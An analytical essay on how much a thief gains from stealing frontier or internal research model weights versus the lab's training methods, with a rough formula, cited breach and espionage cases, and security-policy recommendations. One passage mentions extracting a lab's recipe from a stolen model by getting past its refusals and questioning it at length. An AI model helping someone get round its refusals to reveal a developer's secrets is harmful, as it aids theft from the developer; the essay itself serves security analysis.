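Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone who steals a frontier model's weights can run, fine-tune and profit from the model without doing any research. A stolen insight doesn't come with a model, but the thief can use it in every model they train afterwards, so some insights may be worth more than any single model. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between its answers. A rival that stole the method before researchers published it could have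 made each of its later models much more usable.

A thief needs chips, data and engineers to use an insight, but good methods can make up for some missing chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which matched leading American models on several benchmarks with reportedly about a tenth of the computing. A thief without chips, data or engineers could sell the insight to someone who has them.

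A thief could run a stolen internal research model on the first day, like any other stolen model. The thief would also get some of the recipe, but later and in pieces, because they would have to get past refusals, question the model at length and test its claims. The model could do much of the engineering needed to use the recipe, so the thief would need fewer skilled engineers, but would still need many chips and just as much data.

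Banerjee thinks other countries might pay more than $100 million for frontier weights, although he doubts the weights have much financial value. A seller would find it hard to charge extra for a research recipe that might be made up. A buyer could check a stolen model's abilities in an afternoon, but would have no quick way to check whether its account of its developer's methods is accurate.

### What makes ordinary weights less valuable

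*Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with one of the researchers behind both RAND frameworks. Nevo describes weights as the end product of everything expensive about building a model. He cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model, by contrast, usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, which he calls negligible. He thinks stealing models might advance a thief by years.

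Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about four months. A thief who steals a model already on sale would therefore be about four months ahead of someone who waits and downloads an open one, or less if copying the file and getting it to run takes weeks.

Selling access to the stolen model would probably not be profitable either. Banerjee argues that a country such as Russia lacks the chips and scale to match OpenAI's prices. If the stolen model were unreleased and unusually good value, he expects its developer would release its best model and undercut the thief.

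Rivals can also copy a model's abilities through distillation, without stealing anything. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA accuse China-based companies of distilling American models, which China denies.

It is unclear how much distillation can replace theft. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, a post from early 2025, Miles Brundage thinks people sometimes overstate how much it can. He had not seen conclusive evidence that DeepSeek partly distilled its R1 model from OpenAI's o1, and even if it did, R1 still scored below OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks. He expects some attackers will still want the weights.

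An internal research model has fewer substitutes than ordinary frontier weights. Outsiders cannot distil it, and it may be well ahead of any model on sale, so open-weight developers may need longer to match it. If it is three months ahead of the developer's public models, open models would take about seven months to match it instead of four. A research model could therefore be worth more than ordinary frontier weights even if it had learned nothing from the lab's files.

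### Other ways to get the recipe

The recipe adds little to the value of the weights if the spy can get it more easily elsewhere. For RAND's framework, 20 experts in AI and security judged how feasible each method of attack would be for attackers of different strengths, and discussed the results around a workshop in May 2025. They consistently ranked human sources first, especially employees who accidentally reveal information in conversation, at conferences or on social occasions. They judged that even the weakest attackers, with budgets of up to $1,000 per operation, could feasibly learn from former employees, deceive current ones or use exposed passwords.

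The tools for spying on an AI lab can be simple. According to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found an audio recorder on about 30 September, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Meetings there often covered proprietary research and product plans. Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026, and prosecutors accuse him of planting the device.

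Prosecutors later told the court they had found hundreds of audio files on the engineer's personal computer. According to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026), these included dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from September, many about what "may be trade secrets". Some had machine-generated transcripts, and the files appeared to be carefully sorted by date and named by content.

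The engineer has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. The indictment charges him with intercepting conversations, not with trade-secret theft or economic espionage (Tom's Hardware, *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*, 2026). By early December he was free on a $1 million bond, which prosecutors wanted the court to revoke (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*, 2026).

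The engineer allegedly used OpenAI's internal AI tool to search for documents on which executives were visiting Saudi Arabia and which officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers, according to a court filing that Reuters describes in The Indian Express. The case is therefore not an example of someone getting a recipe out of a model. Prosecutors also say that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly urged him to join a Saudi AI project, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. Hiring is another way to acquire know-how, since new employees bring what they remember.

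If the allegations are true, the recordings would contain decisions from that month, the reasons people gave for them, and the dates, which is the information a stolen model is worst at providing.

The same Reuters report describes several other cases in which people reached a developer's internal information.

| Method | Case | What they reportedly reached |
|---|---|---|
| Copying files as an employee | A former Google engineer, whom a jury convicted in January 2026 | Thousands of pages about Google's AI technology |
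| Breaking into employees' accounts | Researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI, at OpenAI in July 2026 | Some internal systems, including the main code repository |
| Reading staff chat | An outside hacker, at OpenAI in 2023 | Details of GPT-4 |
| Reading staff chat | The security startup Cathedral Systems, at Anthropic in October 2026 | Channels where employees discussed sensitive model details, by the startup's account |

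Anthropic described the last case more mildly. Its spokesperson said the data included some business contacts and basic user account records. In the Google case, the Justice Department said in 2024 that the engineer had taken more than 500 confidential files while covertly working for China-based companies.

Different methods would yield different parts of the example lab's recipe. A thief who broke into the repository would get the whole private training library, while the stolen model could write only fragments of it. An engineer could describe the attention variant or the learning-rate rule in a few sentences. The model would add most on material too bulky for a person to remember and too scattered for a thief to collect quickly, such as years of settings and the names of failed approaches. That advantage may be shrinking because, as the Reuters report points out, AI agents can now search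 a large repository whose complexity might once have deterred attackers.

Banerjee suspects that a thief who takes the weights already has many of the secrets. This is probably right when the thief is an employee or has spent months inside the company's network. It is less certain when the thief copies them at a data centre, for example with help from someone who maintains the servers, because the lab's documents and chat may be stored elsewhere.

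Stolen documents could also make the model more useful to the thief by supplying the lab's internal names, which help to get around the reversal curse, and facts for testing the model's reliability. A thief with a tenth of the lab's memos might therefore get much more out of the model than one with none.

### A rough estimate

RAND does not try to estimate what the theft of a particular insight would be worth. A simple formula can at least show what the answer depends on:

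extra lead = lead from the whole recipe × share recovered and verified × share not available elsewhere

Suppose the whole recipe would save a rival six months of research, the thief can recover and verify 40% of it from the model, and the thief could have got half of that 40% by other means. The recipe information in the model would then save the rival an extra 6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2 months. These three inputs are invented, as are the others in this section unless a source is cited.

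The 40% is a share of the recipe's value, not its length. For example, the model could state half of the recipe, and the thief's checks could keep four-fifths of the true claims. The figure excludes anything the weight file shows directly, which ordinary frontier weights would reveal too.

The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any of them doubles the result. The inputs with the widest plausible range therefore matter most.

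| Input | Low value | High value | Extra lead, with the other inputs unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead from the whole recipe | 3 months | 9 months | 0.6 to 1.8 months |
| Share recovered and verified | 10% | 60% | 0.3 to 1.8 months |
| Share not available elsewhere | 10% | 90% | 0.2 to 2.2 months |

The share not available elsewhere has the widest range because it depends more on the thief than on the model. A state might already have anywhere from almost nothing to nearly everything, depending on whether it has spies in the lab. The share the thief can recover is the next most uncertain.

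The averages also hide whether the model and the thief's other sources cover the same material. Suppose half of the recipe's value, three months, is in routine practice that fills thousands of files, and the other half is in a few ideas that people seldom write down. Suppose also that the thief can recover 70% of the routine practice and 10% of the ideas from the model, which averages to 40% of the recipe's value.

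If the thief's other source is a copy of some of the lab's files, it might supply 80% of the practice and 20% of the ideas. The model adds 3 × 0.7 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 × 0.8, or about 0.7 months. If the other source is a talkative employee, it might supply 20% of the practice and 80% of the ideas, and the model adds 3 × 0.7 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.1 × 0.2, or about 1.7 months. The other source supplies half of the recipe in both cases, but the model is worth over twice as much to the thief with the employee.

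The thief can also gain by using the model to do research. In the earlier example of two thieves, the one with as much computing power as the victim gained 19% in research effort this way, and the one with a tenth as much gained nothing. If the advantage lasts until open models catch up, the thief has about four months with ordinary frontier weights and seven with the internal research model. For the thief with equal computing power, that adds 0.8 months of research with the ordinary weights and 1.3 months with the internal model.

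| Thief | Ordinary frontier weights | Research model, run as a researcher | Recipe in the research model | Research model, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal computing, half of the recipe available elsewhere | 0.8 months | 1.3 months | 1.2 months | 2.5 months |
| Equal computing, spies already in the lab | 0.8 months | 1.3 months | 0.2 months | 1.6 months |
| A tenth of the computing, no spies | 0 | 0 | 0.5 months | 0.5 months |

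The second row shows the result if only 10% of the recipe is unavailable elsewhere. The last row uses 90%, but half the lead from the whole recipe, because some of the lab's methods help only in very large training runs, and half the share recovered and verified, because the thief has fewer chips for testing.

On these numbers, the research model is worth two to three times as much as ordinary frontier weights to a thief with plenty of chips, and the recipe makes up between about a sixth and about half of its total value. A thief with few chips gains only from the recipe. The 19% figure doesn't account for the open models that the thief could already use, so the estimates for running either kind of model are too high. But if computing and research work replace each other less easily, as in the earlier example's alternative case, the gain in effort is 50%. Running the research model for seven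 months would then be worth 3.5 months, nearly three times as much as the recipe.

The calculation measures only the thief's lead in AI research. Nevo worries most about people using stolen weights to do something terrible, and it hardly matters to that danger whether the developer has a better model a few months later. The recipe would usually add little to the danger, though a cheap post-training method could be an exception. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think such a method might let a small team make a public model much more capable.

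### How strongly to guard such weights

Brundage, who previously worked on policy at OpenAI, half-jokingly calls people "security doomers" if they think that AI companies cannot stop sophisticated states from stealing their systems, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He takes their arguments seriously but disagrees about weights. A trillion-parameter model takes up a few terabytes, and almost nobody needs direct access to the file, since even the company's researchers can query the model through a controlled connection. A company can therefore limit how fast data leaves the data centre and require several people to approve any transfer.

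He is much less hopeful about algorithmic secrets. He suspects that protecting a large share of them would cost too much, though he thinks some are worth protecting for a time. On this view, a lab should accept that much of its recipe will leak and focus on protecting its most capable weights.

A calculation by Nevo supports limiting access to the weights. If 50 employees can read them and a lab is 98% sure that each one won't leak them, the chance that none of them does is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. With ten such employees, it is about 82%. A lab can reduce the number of people who can copy the weights much more easily than the number who know how it trains its models.

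Putting the recipe into the weights weakens this argument in one way and strengthens it in another. If much of the recipe leaks anyway, having it in the weights adds little to the damage of a theft, as in the second row of the table. But a lab that guards its best weights well already protects any recipe they contain, without extra measures. Brundage's list of weights that will always deserve strong protection includes models "trained on very sensitive data" and models that cost billions of dollars.

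RAND's advice on training data seems to call for a stricter rule, under which a lab would guard every model as closely as the most sensitive material it was trained on. Computer security has a similar idea called a high-water mark, in which a file takes on the highest classification of anything that went into it. Guarding models this way requires no judgement about what a model remembers, but it treats a model that saw a secret once, and probably cannot state it, the same as one that can explain it in detail. A lab could instead guard each model according to what its own staff can get it to reveal, but a thief with more time might get more.

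The burden of the stricter rule depends on whether it covers only the model file or also the model's answers. Protecting the file at a high level would mostly burden the few people who handle it. Limiting the answers would affect every researcher who uses the model, and a lab that follows RAND's security levels would have to limit them wherever some of those researchers lack clearance for the training material.

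Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a company at the fourth or fifth level would need measures such as isolated facilities shielded against stray electronic signals, vetting to government standards, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. They expect these measures to change how the company operates, and some may be impossible without government help. Brundage thinks requiring a security clearance from everyone involved at the leading American companies is unworkable, because so many of their essential staff are not citizens. Under the stricter rule, those researchers could lose access to the lab's best research tool.

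The earlier formula for research effort gives a rough idea of the loss. Without any model, the victim in that example would have 16% less research effort. A lab would more likely give uncleared staff a model that had not trained on internal material. Suppose internal training makes the lab's agents a quarter more productive. (Google's engineers needed 23% fewer iterations with their customised model, although that is a different measure.) If everyone had to use agents without that training, research effort would fall by about 5%, or a little over half a month of progress in a year.

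The lab can compare that loss with the 1.2 months that a theft of the recipe would give a rival with equal computing power. If the lab cares only about its lead, it should keep training on internal material unless it thinks the chance of theft that year is close to one half. If the rival already has spies in the lab, the theft adds only about 0.2 months, and leaving the material out would shorten the lab's lead by more than the theft would.
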